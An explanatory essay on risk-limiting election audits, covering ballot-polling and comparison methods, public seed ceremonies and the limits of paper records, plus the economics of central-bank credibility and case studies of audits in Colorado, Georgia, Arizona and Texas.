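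The 5 percent is the largest chance that an audit will confirm the reported winner if that winner is wrong. It is not the chance that a confirmed winner is wrong, which also depends on how often reported winners are wrong. If 1 percent of reported winners were wrong, then in 2,000 contests audits would confirm the 1,980 correct winners and, on average, at most one of the 20 wrong ones, so at most about one confirmed winner in 2,000 would be wrong.

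The proof doesn't assume that the reported share *p* is accurate, so the guarantee holds even if *p* is wrong, but the audit may then take far longer. Suppose officials report 60 to 40 when Alice really won by 54 to 46. A sample of 1,000 ballots that split 540 to 460 would leave *T* at about 0.015, and the auditors would probably have to count every ballot to confirm Alice's eight-point win. Stark's ALPHA method avoids this by replacing *p* with an estimate of Alice's share, updated before each draw from the ballots already read. The proof still works because the auditors fix each estimate before they see the next ballot. In some of Stark's examples, ALPHA needs 100,000 times fewer ballots than BRAVO.

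### How many ballots auditors need

Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give a formula for the average number of ballots in a BRAVO audit when the reported result is accurate:

average sample ≈ 2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*²

Here *m* is the margin, the difference between the two candidates' shares, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula holds because each ballot adds about *m*²/2 to the logarithm of *T* on average, and the logarithm has to rise from 0 to ln(1/*α*), which is about 3 for a 5 percent risk limit. At 60 to 40, the margin is 0.2 and each ballot adds about 0.02, so auditors need about 150 ballots. At 51 to 49, the margin is a tenth as large and each ballot adds only about 0.0002, so they need about 15,000 ballots, a hundred times as many.

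The formula does not include the number of voters. A random ballot from a race that Alice won by 51 to 49 has a 51 percent chance of being hers, whether there are one million ballots or ten million. Ottoboni and colleagues confirmed this with simulations of their own, very similar method. At a 2 percent margin, auditors had to draw about 40,000 ballots out of a million, or about 42,000 out of ten million, to have a 90 percent chance of finishing with their first sample. With 100,000 ballots, they had to draw about 30,000, which is a smaller sample but a much larger share of the total. Many people expect a bigger election to need a proportionally bigger sample, and small samples make some voters uneasy.

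The number of ballots a ballot-polling audit needs to sample depends partly on luck. According to *rlacalc*, an online calculator for planning audits, one audit in ten needs more than twice the average sample, and one in a hundred needs more than four times the average. Even so, most large elections can be checked this way with small samples. Lindeman and colleagues looked at 255 state-level US presidential contests from 1992 to 2008 and found that the median expected sample was 307 ballots.

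### Comparing ballots with the machine's records

Close races take far less work to audit if the scanner keeps a cast vote record, its own reading of each ballot, and auditors can match every record to its paper ballot. The auditors draw ballots at random and compare a human reading of each one with the scanner's record.

Suppose a million people voted and the scanners reported 510,000 votes for Alice and 490,000 for Bob. If Alice did not really win, the scanners must have recorded at least 10,000 Bob votes as Alice votes, or one record in a hundred. Each ballot drawn at random and checked against its record then has at least a 1 percent chance of revealing a false one. The chance that 298 draws reveal none is at most 0.99 to the power of 298, or about 5 percent. If the reported margin is 60 to 40, at least one record in ten must be false for Alice not to have won, and 29 draws without an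 error are enough to bring the chance down to about 5 percent.

The formula in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives slightly larger numbers, about 311 and 31, because it allows for an occasional mistake. If it didn't, finding a single Bob vote recorded as an Alice vote would force a full hand count. Under this formula, at a 2 percent margin, that mistake adds about 340 ballots to the sample, and a blank ballot recorded as an Alice vote adds about 70.

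| Reported result | Ballot polling, average sample | Ballot comparison, no errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 150 | 31 |
| 55 to 45 | 600 | 62 |
| 52.5 to 47.5 | 2,400 | 125 |
| 51 to 49 | 15,000 | 311 |

*Ballots needed in a two-candidate race at a 5 percent risk limit, from the two formulas above.*

The sample for a comparison audit grows only tenfold when the margin shrinks tenfold. Appel and Stark give the example of California's 2018 primary for governor, in which seven million people voted and the second-placed candidate, who advanced to the general election, beat the third by a margin of 8.76 percent. A comparison audit would have needed about 80 ballots from the whole state if it found no errors, while ballot polling would have needed 443 on average.

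Many places cannot run such an audit. When voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, it mixes up the order to protect privacy, so auditors may have to search through half a box to find one ballot. They can instead compare whole boxes with the scanner's subtotals, but then they must read every ballot in each box they choose. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) reports that this would take over 500,000 readings in Connecticut at a 1 percent margin.

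### Rolling the dice last

All of these calculations assume that nobody can predict which ballots the auditors will draw. Colorado officials, like Georgia's, roll ten-sided dice in a public ceremony to produce a 20-digit seed. A published formula turns the seed into a long list of random-looking numbers, which determine which ballots are drawn. Anyone can run the formula on the seed and get the same list. There are 10²⁰ possible seeds, so nobody can prepare for them all, and spectators can see that no official chose the seed.

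Officials must commit to the results before the ceremony, by publishing them or fixing them in some other way the public can verify. If a dishonest official in the 51-to-49 race learned the seed a day early, she would know which 311 ballots the auditors were going to read. She could leave those records alone and falsify 10,000 of the other 999,689. The auditors would follow every step of the procedure, find 311 perfect matches, and confirm the wrong winner. Their chance of catching the fraud would have dropped from about 95 percent to zero.

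An official who can still change the results after the draw does not need to know the seed in advance. She can falsify records, wait for the draw and then correct the ones that auditors are about to check. Appel and Stark cite a similar abuse in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where officials altered the tallies of precincts after they were drawn for a recount, so that the inspection would find no discrepancies.

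The physical order of the ballots also has to be fixed before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise, Ottoboni and colleagues warn, an attacker could put ballots that support a false result in the positions the auditors will draw. They add that there is no obvious way to prove afterwards that the auditors pulled the right ballots, so observers have to be present.

### Other voting rules and smaller samples

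BRAVO handles only some kinds of election and requires auditors to draw ballots with replacement. Stark (2020) introduced a more general framework, SHANGRLA, in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*. For many voting rules, it reduces checking the outcome to testing whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than 1/2. In a race between Alice and Bob, a ballot for Alice counts as 1, a ballot for Bob as 0 and any other ballot as 1/2. If 48 ballots out of 100 are for Alice, 42 are for Bob and 10 are blank, the average is 0.53, so Alice won.

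Other rules need different numbers. If Alice needs more than two thirds of the valid votes to win, each of her ballots counts as 3/4 and each valid ballot for someone else as 0, so the average is above 1/2 only if she wins. For instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates, auditors check several such averages. Comparison audits also fit the framework, with a list of the scanner's errors instead of votes. Statisticians can therefore improve every kind of audit by improving one test. San Francisco tried the method in a pilot audit in November 2019.

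Recent research has mostly tried to reduce the work audits require. BRAVO lets an audit stop after any single ballot, but officials usually draw a round of hundreds or thousands of ballots before doing any calculations, so they cannot use that flexibility. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2021) designed MINERVA, a more efficient ballot-polling audit for sampling in rounds.

Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states with moderate margins, 95 to 99 percent of the audit time goes into preparing the manifest rather than reading ballots, because someone must count the paper in every box. They propose that officials weigh the boxes, use the weights to rule out large errors in the scanner's box counts, and count a random selection of boxes by hand. In their model, this method cuts the total time for a comparison audit in California at a 3 percent margin by a factor of about 438.

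They also suggest a way to run comparison audits when ballots are out of order. If the scanner prints a number on each ballot, auditors can pick a ballot at random and look up its record, which is much easier than searching for the ballot that matches a record. But an attacker could print the same number on many ballots. Those ballots would all lead to one honest record, and false records with no matching ballot would never be checked, so auditors must also check the sample for repeated numbers. In Connecticut at a 1 percent margin, the method needs 55 percent fewer ballots than MINERVA.

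Auditors can reduce the number of ballots they examine even more by testing a narrower claim. In a parliamentary system, voters may care most about whether the governing party really won a majority. Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, test only that. India's lower house has 543 seats, so a majority is 272. Suppose a party reportedly won 300. If it did not really win a majority, at least 29 of those reported wins must be false. Auditors keep a running number for each seat, much like *T*, and stop once the product of the 29 smallest numbers reaches 20. Those numbers need to average only about 1.11, whereas confirming a single seat takes 20. In simulations, some of which used data from India's 2014 election, this method cut the number of ballots by a factor of up to almost a thousand. It does not confirm who won any individual seat.

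*Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method that checks only whether a scanner's record of a ballot differs from the paper, and treats every difference as if it were the most damaging kind. Auditors may then need much larger samples, but they can audit elections under some complicated voting rules for which no efficient audit existed. The method is also easier to explain, which matters if ordinary observers are to judge whether an audit was sound.

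### What the guarantee assumes

A risk-limiting audit can show that the machines counted the paper records well enough to find the right winner, but not that the records themselves are accurate. Appel and Stark warn that an audit of inaccurate records may confirm a wrong winner or even overturn a correct one, because the auditors would treat those records as the truth.

A risk-limiting audit needs a complete set of paper ballots to sample from. Suppose voters cast a million ballots, but the manifest lists only 980,000, and officials report that Alice beat Bob 51 to 49 among those. No random draw can reach the missing 20,000, which might include enough votes for Bob to erase Alice's lead. Officials should therefore not copy the manifest from the scanners, since people sometimes scan a box twice or forget one. If a ballot is on the manifest but missing from its box, auditors can count it as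 whatever would hurt the reported winner most.

The chain of custody must also be sound. Appel and Stark recommend a compliance audit, which examines the paper trail before anyone relies on it. Officials check that the number of ballots sent to each polling place equals the number that came back used, spoiled or blank, and that no place returned more ballots than it had voters. They compare the numbers on the boxes' seals with the written log and review video of the storeroom. They also check that only eligible voters cast the ballots. The compliance audit produces no figure like a risk limit, so the 5 percent applies only to errors in counting. A voter who suspects that someone swapped a box of ballots overnight has to judge the seals and logs without such a figure.

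Finally, the ballots must record what the voters chose. When voters fill in ovals with a pen, software cannot change their marks. But some places have every voter use a ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints the completed ballot. Appel and Stark object that a hacked device could print the wrong name and most voters would not notice. In a 2018 election in Tennessee, 47 percent of voters never looked at their printed ballots, which listed 18 contests, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds. In a mock election with real voters, researchers had the devices change one vote on every ballot, and only 7 percent of the voters noticed.

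Appel and Stark then work out what a hacker could do. If the devices change 5 percent of the votes in one contest and 7 percent of the affected voters notice and get a new ballot, 4.65 percent of the votes stay changed. If those votes went from Bob to Alice, her margin would be 9.3 percentage points too high. About one voter in 285 would complain, and officials would have no way to tell whether the machine had changed the vote or the voter had pressed the wrong name. An RLA would then confirm Alice's win, because the paper ballots would show that she won.

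Rivest had argued in 2008 that these devices are still software-independent, because enough voters will be alert for someone to detect the misbehavior. If voters were not alert enough, he thought, officials might need to educate them. He also argued that the definition requires only that people can detect and report a fault, not that they can prove it.

Appel and Stark reply that this makes the definition too weak. They propose two stricter requirements. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes an outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome, whatever the software did. In their view, hand-marked ballots with good custody and audits meet both requirements and ballot-marking devices meet neither. Stark also doubts that educating voters will help, reporting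 that people rarely noticed errors even when signs and poll workers had told them to check.

Rivest's defense is partly convincing. In an election with a million voters, one complaint per 285 voters would mean about 3,500 complaints, and if nearly all of them said that the machine had changed a Bob vote to an Alice vote, officials could hardly dismiss them as voters' mistakes. But Bob's supporters could make the same complaints about a machine that worked correctly. Even if everyone believed the complaints, the paper ballots would not show who had won, and officials would have to hold the election again.

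Appel and Stark would make hand-marked ballots the default and keep the devices for people who want them, particularly voters with disabilities who cannot use a pen. This would also limit the harm a hacker could do. If 2 percent of voters used the devices, the same attack would shift the margin by less than 0.2 percentage points.

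## The economic theory of central-bank mandates

Since nobody can check an interest rate against a correct figure, economists have looked for other reasons to believe a central bank's promise of low inflation. They ask what a policymaker would gain by breaking the promise, and whether a law could remove that gain.

### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if a policymaker has good reason to announce it now but will have good reason to abandon it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that once houses are standing on the plain, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. Unless a law forbids building there, they build, and the government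 pays for the dams.

Kydland and Prescott argued that a government has a reason to break a promise of zero inflation. Suppose firms and workers agree on next year's wages, expecting prices to stay level. If prices then rise, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people, so the government would now like some inflation. Workers can foresee this and ask for higher wages in advance, and the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs.

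Kydland and Prescott would deny discretion even to policymakers who are not "stupid or evil", because choosing the best action at each moment leads to a worse result overall. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. The economist Stanley Fischer explained that the general case for binding rules had looked weak before 1977, since a government with discretion could always do whatever the best rule required. Kydland and Prescott showed that people may be right to distrust a government's promise even when the government has their interests at heart.

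### A worked example

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the problem to one formula for society's loss in a given year:

loss = (*a*/2) × inflation² − *b* × (inflation − expected inflation)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows at an increasing rate as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which creates extra jobs and reduces the real value of the government's debts. In 1981, when US public debt was around $1 trillion, one percentage point of surprise inflation would have saved the government about $10 billion.

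People form their expectations and agree on wages before the government chooses inflation. An extra point of inflation does harm equal to *a* times the current rate and brings a benefit of *b*, so the government raises inflation until the two are equal, at *b*/*a*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, that rate is 4 percent. The government would choose it whatever people expected. People know this, so they expect 4 percent and are not surprised.

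| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

*Society's loss when a is 1 and b is 4. A negative loss is a gain.*

With discretion, inflation is 4 percent and the loss is 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation and people believed it, the loss would be 0. Employment is the same in both cases, so the 4 percent inflation has no benefit. But if people believed the promise of zero inflation, the government could reduce its loss from 0 to −8 by breaking it, so they don't believe it. Delivering zero inflation when people expect 4 percent would be worse than discretion, because wages would be too high, firms would cut jobs, and the loss would be 16.

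A government that will face the same public next year does have some reason to keep its word. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise, people expect 4 percent for one year and then trust the government again. Cheating on a promise of zero gains 8 this year and costs 8 next year. Governments care a little less about next year, so the gain is still larger than the cost. A promise of slightly higher inflation is easier to believe, because breaking it gains less. If a loss next year counts *q* times as much as a loss today, the lowest believable rate is

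(*b*/*a*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)

This is about 0.2 percent if *q* is 0.9 and 1.3 percent if *q* is 0.5. A government at war cares mostly about the present, so its promises are less credible.

In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff calls reputation fragile. Models in which reputation keeps inflation low usually also allow an outcome in which the public always distrusts the government and is right to do so. Economists have therefore looked for legal arrangements that would make low inflation believable.

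### A conservative central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who acts as if *a* were 5 would choose inflation of 4/5, or 0.8 percent. People would expect that rate, and society's loss would fall from 8 to 0.32. A banker who disliked inflation even more would choose a rate closer to zero.

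This works less well when the economy suffers shocks. Suppose *b* is 2 in calm years and 6 in emergencies such as wars, when extra jobs and revenue are worth more. Calm years and emergencies are equally likely, and people must agree on wages before they know which is coming.

| Arrangement | Inflation in a calm year | Inflation in an emergency | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government with full discretion | 2 | 6 | 6 |
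| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conservative banker (acts as if *a* is 5) | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Best possible policy | −2 | 2 | −2 |

*Results from Barro and Gordon's formula when a is really 1.*

The best policy allows 2 percent inflation in an emergency and makes up for it with falling prices in calm years, so that people expect zero inflation on average. The conservative banker keeps average inflation low but hardly responds to the emergency. If she disliked inflation even more, she would respond less, and the average loss would rise again. Rogoff reached a similar conclusion in his own model, where the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight, and employment varies more when there are large shocks.

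The economist Robert Hall compared tough central bankers to tough judges in a comment on Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). A central banker who is too tough does not care about recessions, just as an overly tough judge may convict the innocent. Hall also said he was puzzled that central banks were then keeping inflation close to zero, when the theory predicted that they would inflate.

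### A performance contract

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed how to remove the excess inflation without weakening the response to shocks. The government appoints a banker who shares the public's preferences and reduces her reward as inflation rises. In the example, the right penalty is 4 for each percentage point of inflation, which leads her to choose *b* − 4. Inflation is then −2 percent in calm years and 2 percent in emergencies, which is the best possible policy.

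However, the contract has to suit the banker, because one who cares only about her pay will push inflation too low. Someone also has to enforce it, and a government that secretly welcomes surprise inflation will not want to punish the banker for it. Walsh (1995) replies in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* that a law is harder to change than a policy, and that changing it in public hurts the government politically.

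Rogoff discusses a broader version of the second objection, that an independent central bank is a "mere veil" because the government will overrule it as soon as the two seriously disagree. He answers that legislatures are slow. Surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so some legislators will always want to use their powers to delay an override. Kydland and Prescott had suggested a similar delay, in which new monetary rules would take effect only after two years.

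A numerical target can have the same effect as Walsh's contract, according to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. In the example, the government would tell the banker to aim for −4 percent inflation, and her temptation to create surprise inflation would raise the average to zero. Such a target would do little to help the public judge the bank, because they would see the bank miss it by about four percentage points year after year. The public could judge the bank more easily if the target were the inflation rate the government wants.

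### New Zealand's published target

New Zealand's central bank law of 1964 listed economic growth, social welfare, trade, production, full employment and stable prices as goals of monetary policy. The Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which both major parties supported, replaced these with the single goal of stable prices. The Finance Minister and the bank's Governor then set a numerical target for that goal in a public document, the Policy Targets Agreement.

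The early agreements, as Walsh describes them, set an inflation target of 0 to 2 percent a year, measured by the Department of Statistics's consumer price index. They listed events that could excuse a miss: price shocks from abroad, changes in sales taxes or government charges, natural disasters, and disease among the country's livestock. Within these terms, the Governor could run monetary policy without interference, but was personally responsible for the result and could lose the job over it. The government could change the target only in public.

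The Reserve Bank therefore had instrument independence but no goal independence, the combination that Debelle and Fischer recommended. They argued that theories like Rogoff's and Walsh's assume the bank has a clear objective and give no reason to let it choose its own. One of Walsh's models gives a reason not to, because a central banker who may choose her own measure of success picks inflation alone, however much the public cares about jobs. Just as a government gains by appointing someone tougher on inflation than itself, the banker gains by committing herself to be tougher still.

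Much of the New Zealand public seems to have waited for results before trusting the Act, as people should if their trust is to be warranted. In the Reserve Bank's own survey, expected inflation fell only after actual inflation had fallen. One statistical test that Walsh cites found that the target lacked credibility until mid-1992, by which time the bank had kept inflation inside the range for more than six months. Another study was more favorable to the Act. It found that the gap between the public's forecasts and the bank's narrowed after the Act, and that inflation fell faster than either the public or the bank had predicted.

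### What an outsider can check

A citizen can compare inflation with the target without understanding the bank's forecasts or models. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. Guy Debelle, then a deputy governor of Australia's central bank, made a similar point in his 2017 speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. "A track record requires a track," he said, and inflation targets gave central banks one.

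A central bank's good record is stronger evidence of competence when an incompetent bank would have been less likely to achieve it. If a competent bank meets its target in 80 percent of years and an incompetent one in 40 percent, one success doubles the odds that the bank is competent, and five independent successes multiply them by 32. Real successes are weaker evidence because low inflation this year makes low inflation next year more likely. Inflation targets are also easier to meet in some periods. Debelle notes that China's entry into the world economy helped hold prices down in the years when inflation targeting gained its good reputation. If an incompetent bank would have met the target in 70 percent of those years, and a competent one still in 80 percent, each success multiplies the odds by only 1.14.

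Citizens also have to trust the inflation figure. New Zealand's agreement used an index that the Reserve Bank did not compile, which was a good safeguard. But in 1995 the bank forecast that consumer price inflation would exceed 3 percent, and argued that "underlying" inflation, which it estimated itself, would peak at 1.9 percent, just inside the target range. The adjustment may have been fair, since the agreement excused some price rises, but the bank was now calculating the number by which others were supposed to judge it. A bank that had made a mistake would also have had a strong incentive to produce a similar number.

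### When the comparison misleads

Inflation today depends largely on decisions and contracts that people made months or years ago. A central bank can therefore meet its inflation target while making a serious mistake, and a new governor may take the blame for a predecessor's policy.

Barro and Gordon consider a public that can't fully distinguish bad policy from economic shocks. It has to pick some level of inflation above which it stops trusting the central bank, so it will sometimes punish a bank that did nothing wrong. A list of accepted excuses like New Zealand's reduces this problem, but Rogoff doubts that anyone can foresee every emergency. A vague escape clause is easy to abuse, and a very detailed one may be so complicated that only the government can tell whether the bank has complied.

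A bank with several goals can usually point to one that it has met. Walsh mentions the US Federal Reserve, which became harder to evaluate because it used target ranges for several measures of the money supply at once. But a bank judged only on inflation could cause a needless recession to hold inflation at 1 percent and still pass. Debelle and Fischer worried that independent bankers with inflation-only contracts would do this, which is partly why they wanted central banks to answer to elected representatives.

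People may also disagree about the target. In the early 1990s, New Zealand aimed for 0 to 2 percent inflation while the British government chose 1 to 4 percent, and hitting either range is no evidence that it was the right one. For financial stability, the target itself is harder to define. Debelle observes that everyone agrees there was instability in 2008, but that it is much harder to agree on what stability consists of. Outsiders then have no figure to compare with a target, and the bank largely defines its own success.

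### Who should choose the goal

Critics object that unelected officials should not make decisions that affect everyone's jobs and savings. Debelle calls this misplaced, because politicians set goals in many fields and leave civil servants to pursue them. His answer is good when the goal is precise, but a central bank's choice of means can also be political. Higher interest rates help savers at the expense of borrowers. Large-scale bond purchases by a central bank tend to raise the prices of houses and other assets, which helps their owners. Debelle replies that monetary policy has always had such effects and that unemployment matters more for the distribution of income, but he accepts that larger effects could weaken the case for instrument independence.

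A target also leaves open how quickly the bank should reach it. Debelle and Fischer give the example of Germany in 1991, when the central bank saw inflation rising. It could have raised short-term interest rates to, say, 15 percent and prevented some of that inflation, but the economy would have lost output. It chose to act more gradually. Choosing between fewer lost jobs and lower inflation is a value judgment, and in Germany the bank made it with very little formal accountability to the legislature.

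Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed conditions for legitimate delegation in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). In his view, legislators should hand a task to an independent agency only if they can state the goal clearly, society's preferences about it are reasonably settled, politicians' own promises would not be credible, and there are grounds to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency should not make major choices about society's values or about who gets what. Tucker also wants the legislature to define the agency's powers, the agency to publish the principles by which it will use them, and everyone to know in advance who decides what in an emergency.

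Controlling inflation meets these conditions fairly well, and safeguarding financial stability less well. I think a skeptic would be right to object that preferring stable prices to, for example, full employment is a political choice that benefits some people more than others. But this is an argument for leaving the goal with elected politicians, as Tucker and Debelle both do. The objection is stronger against a bank with a vague mandate, which has to make that choice itself.

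One compromise is to let elected politicians overrule the bank, with a penalty for doing so. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann in which the government never overrules the bank, but the threat makes a conservative banker respond more strongly to large shocks.

### When officials should not answer to voters

Elections are the usual way to keep officials honest, but the people who set interest rates are exempt from them. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) work out when such an exemption makes sense. In their model, an official makes two successive decisions, each between two options. The official knows which option is best for the public but may not share the public's interests. A "politician" faces an election between the two decisions, and a "judge" does not.

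Suppose the option that most people favor is right 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of officials share the public's interests. Voters won't learn whether the first decision was right until after the election. The expected number of correct decisions, out of two, is then as follows:

- Two referendums produce 1.2.
- A judge follows her own judgment both times and produces 1.6.
- A politician who wants above all to stay in office takes the popular option first and follows her own judgment after the election. She produces 0.6 + 0.8, or 1.4, and voters learn nothing about her from the first decision.
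- A politician who cares more about her legacy follows her own judgment from the start. Voters replace her if she chooses the unpopular option, which removes some bad officials, and the result is about 1.63.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, elections therefore do harm only when officials want to keep their jobs badly enough to pander. If voters are likely to learn before the next election whether a decision was right, even an ambitious politician does best by getting it right. Research they cite found lower household electricity prices in US states where voters elect the regulators. This fits their theory, although it could also mean that elected regulators serve consumers better.

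Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials should not face election when the public knows little about the question, the answer is hard to find, and the results take a long time to appear. Interest-rate decisions have all three features. But they also argue that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones, because a politician's choices help voters decide whether to keep her, while a judge's choices have no such use. They would also leave the most important decisions to elected officials or voters. These conclusions fit an arrangement in which politicians choose the inflation target and the central bank chooses the interest rate.

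The judge's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that 80 percent of officials share the public's interests. If only 55 percent did, a judge would produce 1.1 correct decisions and referendums would be better. Maskin and Tirole take the share as given, but a real public has to estimate it, which is hard because results are slow to appear. Slow results are also the justification for shielding officials from voters. A published target gives people some evidence about their officials, but only on the matters it covers.

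## Election audits in practice

California began requiring checks of its vote counts in the 1960s, but by 2008 fewer than half of US states had followed. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, Nebraska is now the only state whose law does not require post-election audits. As of August 2026, 36 states required traditional audits and only seven required risk-limiting audits (RLAs). In a traditional audit, officials typically hand-count a fixed share of precincts or machines, however close the race was. That share can be far more than is needed to confirm a landslide and far too little to confirm a close result.

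### Colorado, 2017

Colorado's legislature voted for risk-limiting audits in 2009, but the state did not run one until November 2017, when it became the first to do so statewide. That year's ballot had no statewide contest, so counties audited local ones, with a risk limit of 9 percent. The hand readings supported the reported winners. Colorado has audited every election since, under secretaries of state from both parties. Wayne Williams, a Republican, announced the third audit in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado's county clerks wrap up third risk-limiting audit* (2018), and Jena Griswold, a Democrat, announced the latest.

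Colorado has never found an audit discrepancy caused by voting equipment not working as designed, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). This is a narrower claim than "no discrepancies", because auditors can also cause discrepancies by misreading a ballot or typing in the wrong name. The record is good evidence that Colorado's scanners work, but weaker evidence that the audits would catch a wrong winner, because no audited contest is known to have had one.

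### Georgia's full hand count, 2020

After the November 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in Georgia by about 14,000 votes out of five million. Brad Raffensperger, the Republican secretary of state, had to choose a contest for the state's first statewide audit, and he chose the presidential race. Because the margin was so small, a ballot-polling audit with a risk limit of 10 percent would have required workers to find and check a random sample of more than half a million ballots on average. Reading every ballot was simpler, so pairs of workers in all 159 counties sorted the ballots by candidate and counted the piles while monitors from both parties watched.

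The hand count turned up almost 6,000 votes missing from the reported totals. In Floyd County, workers had failed to scan about 2,600 ballots. In Fayette, Walton and Douglas counties, they had scanned the ballots but not uploaded the memory cards that held the results. Trump had won most of the missing votes, and adding them cut Biden's lead by about 1,400. Apart from these, the hand and machine totals differed by about 0.1 percent, which is within the usual error of counting by hand.

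Careless handling, not faulty or hacked software, caused the missing votes. An audit that only sampled ballots might have overlooked the unscanned ones in Floyd County if officials had copied the manifest from the scanners. Comparing the number of voters with the number of votes, as Appel and Stark recommend, would have exposed the problem in each of these counties.

A year after the hand count, Governor Brian Kemp sent the State Election Board a list of 36 apparent errors in Fulton County's audit records, including batches that workers had entered twice. Investigators blamed human error and concluded that the mistakes had not affected the outcome.

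Georgia corrected the machine count for the missing votes and certified it. Trump then requested a machine recount, which Biden won by 11,779 votes. In January 2021, Trump telephoned Raffensperger and asked him to find 11,780 more. Trump still rejected the result after three counts had agreed on the winner, including a hand count watched by Republican monitors. The audit's records show that Georgia caught real errors and that they were too small to change the outcome, but not how many of Trump's voters found this convincing.

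### Arizona's review, 2021

Biden also won Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, by about 45,000 votes out of 2.1 million. The county had passed its legally required audit, in which boards appointed by the parties counted a sample by hand and found no differences. It had also hired two accredited laboratories to examine its machines. The Republican leaders of the state senate nevertheless subpoenaed the ballots and machines and ordered their own review, which they called an audit.

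The Arizona senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a small Florida security company with no experience auditing elections. Its chief executive, Doug Logan, had spread claims that Trump's defeat was fraudulent. The senate paid the company $150,000 and groups led by Trump's allies contributed about $5.7 million, so most of the money came from people who wanted the review to reach a particular conclusion.

The company tried to keep its procedures secret until a judge ordered it to release them, and it changed some of them as it went along. Counters began with blue pens, which can leave marks that a scanner reads as votes, and switched colors after a reporter objected. Three people at a time tallied ballots as they passed on a rotating stand, and the rules did not require all three tallies to agree. Other workers photographed ballots to look for bamboo fibers, because of a rumor that someone had flown in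 fake ballots from Asia. In July, after the senate's president said that the totals did not match the county's, the senate added a separate machine count of the number of ballots.

In September, Cyber Ninjas reported 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than the official count. Its report also listed tens of thousands of ballots as questionable, for instance because the voter seemed to have moved. The county checked these claims and found fewer than 100 that might have been a problem. The county also had to replace its voting machines, at a cost of almost $3 million, because nobody could show what had happened to them while the reviewers had them.

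Cyber Ninjas' finding that Biden won deserves some weight, because reviewers who wanted Trump to win would have been unlikely to report it if their count had shown a Trump win. Their exact totals deserve very little weight. If they had announced that Trump won, outsiders would have had no good way to tell whether the result was a discovery, a mistake or a fraud.

Barry Burden, a political scientist, and Trey Grayson, a Republican who had run Kentucky's elections, examined the review while it was still under way. They concluded that it did not meet the standards of a proper audit or recount. They objected mostly to the process, citing biased funding, inexperienced contractors, unstable procedures and poor access for observers. Verified Voting, a nonpartisan group that promotes paper ballots, lists a guide to telling true audits from "sham reviews" in *Audits*.

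Officials audit every election the law covers, whoever wins, under rules they adopted beforehand. Arizona's Republican state senators, by contrast, ordered their audit after their presidential candidate had lost. It covered only the county that had decided the state, and only the races for president and US senator, both of which Democrats had won.

### The November 2026 audits

Texas held its first statewide risk-limiting audit (RLA) in November 2026, after Democrats won many races across the country. The Democrat James Talarico had just beaten the Republican Ken Paxton for the US Senate by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. The legislature had ordered the audits in 2021, as Radcliffe (2026) explains in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, and officials had spent five years on pilots. The timing might have looked suspicious, but nobody in 2021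 could have known who would win the first race to be audited.

The legislature left one important choice to the secretary of state, who picks the race or races to audit, according to Verified Voting. He picked only the Senate contest, which was easy to confirm. At a 12-point margin and a 5 percent risk limit, ballot polling needs about 400 ballots on average, in a state where almost ten million people voted. Officials rolled ten-sided dice on November 18, and counties then began checking the ballots. Radcliffe's report dates from that week, before there was a result. Texas law requires the secretary of state to publish the result within days of the audit's end.

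Two conservative commentators had already dismissed the audit. One of them, Lara Logan, called it "worse than useless" because it would look at only a fraction of the votes. She is wrong, because 400 well-chosen ballots are normally plenty for a race with a 12-point margin. She also wanted an investigation of whether the voters were eligible, but a hand count can't determine that because a ballot does not show who cast it.

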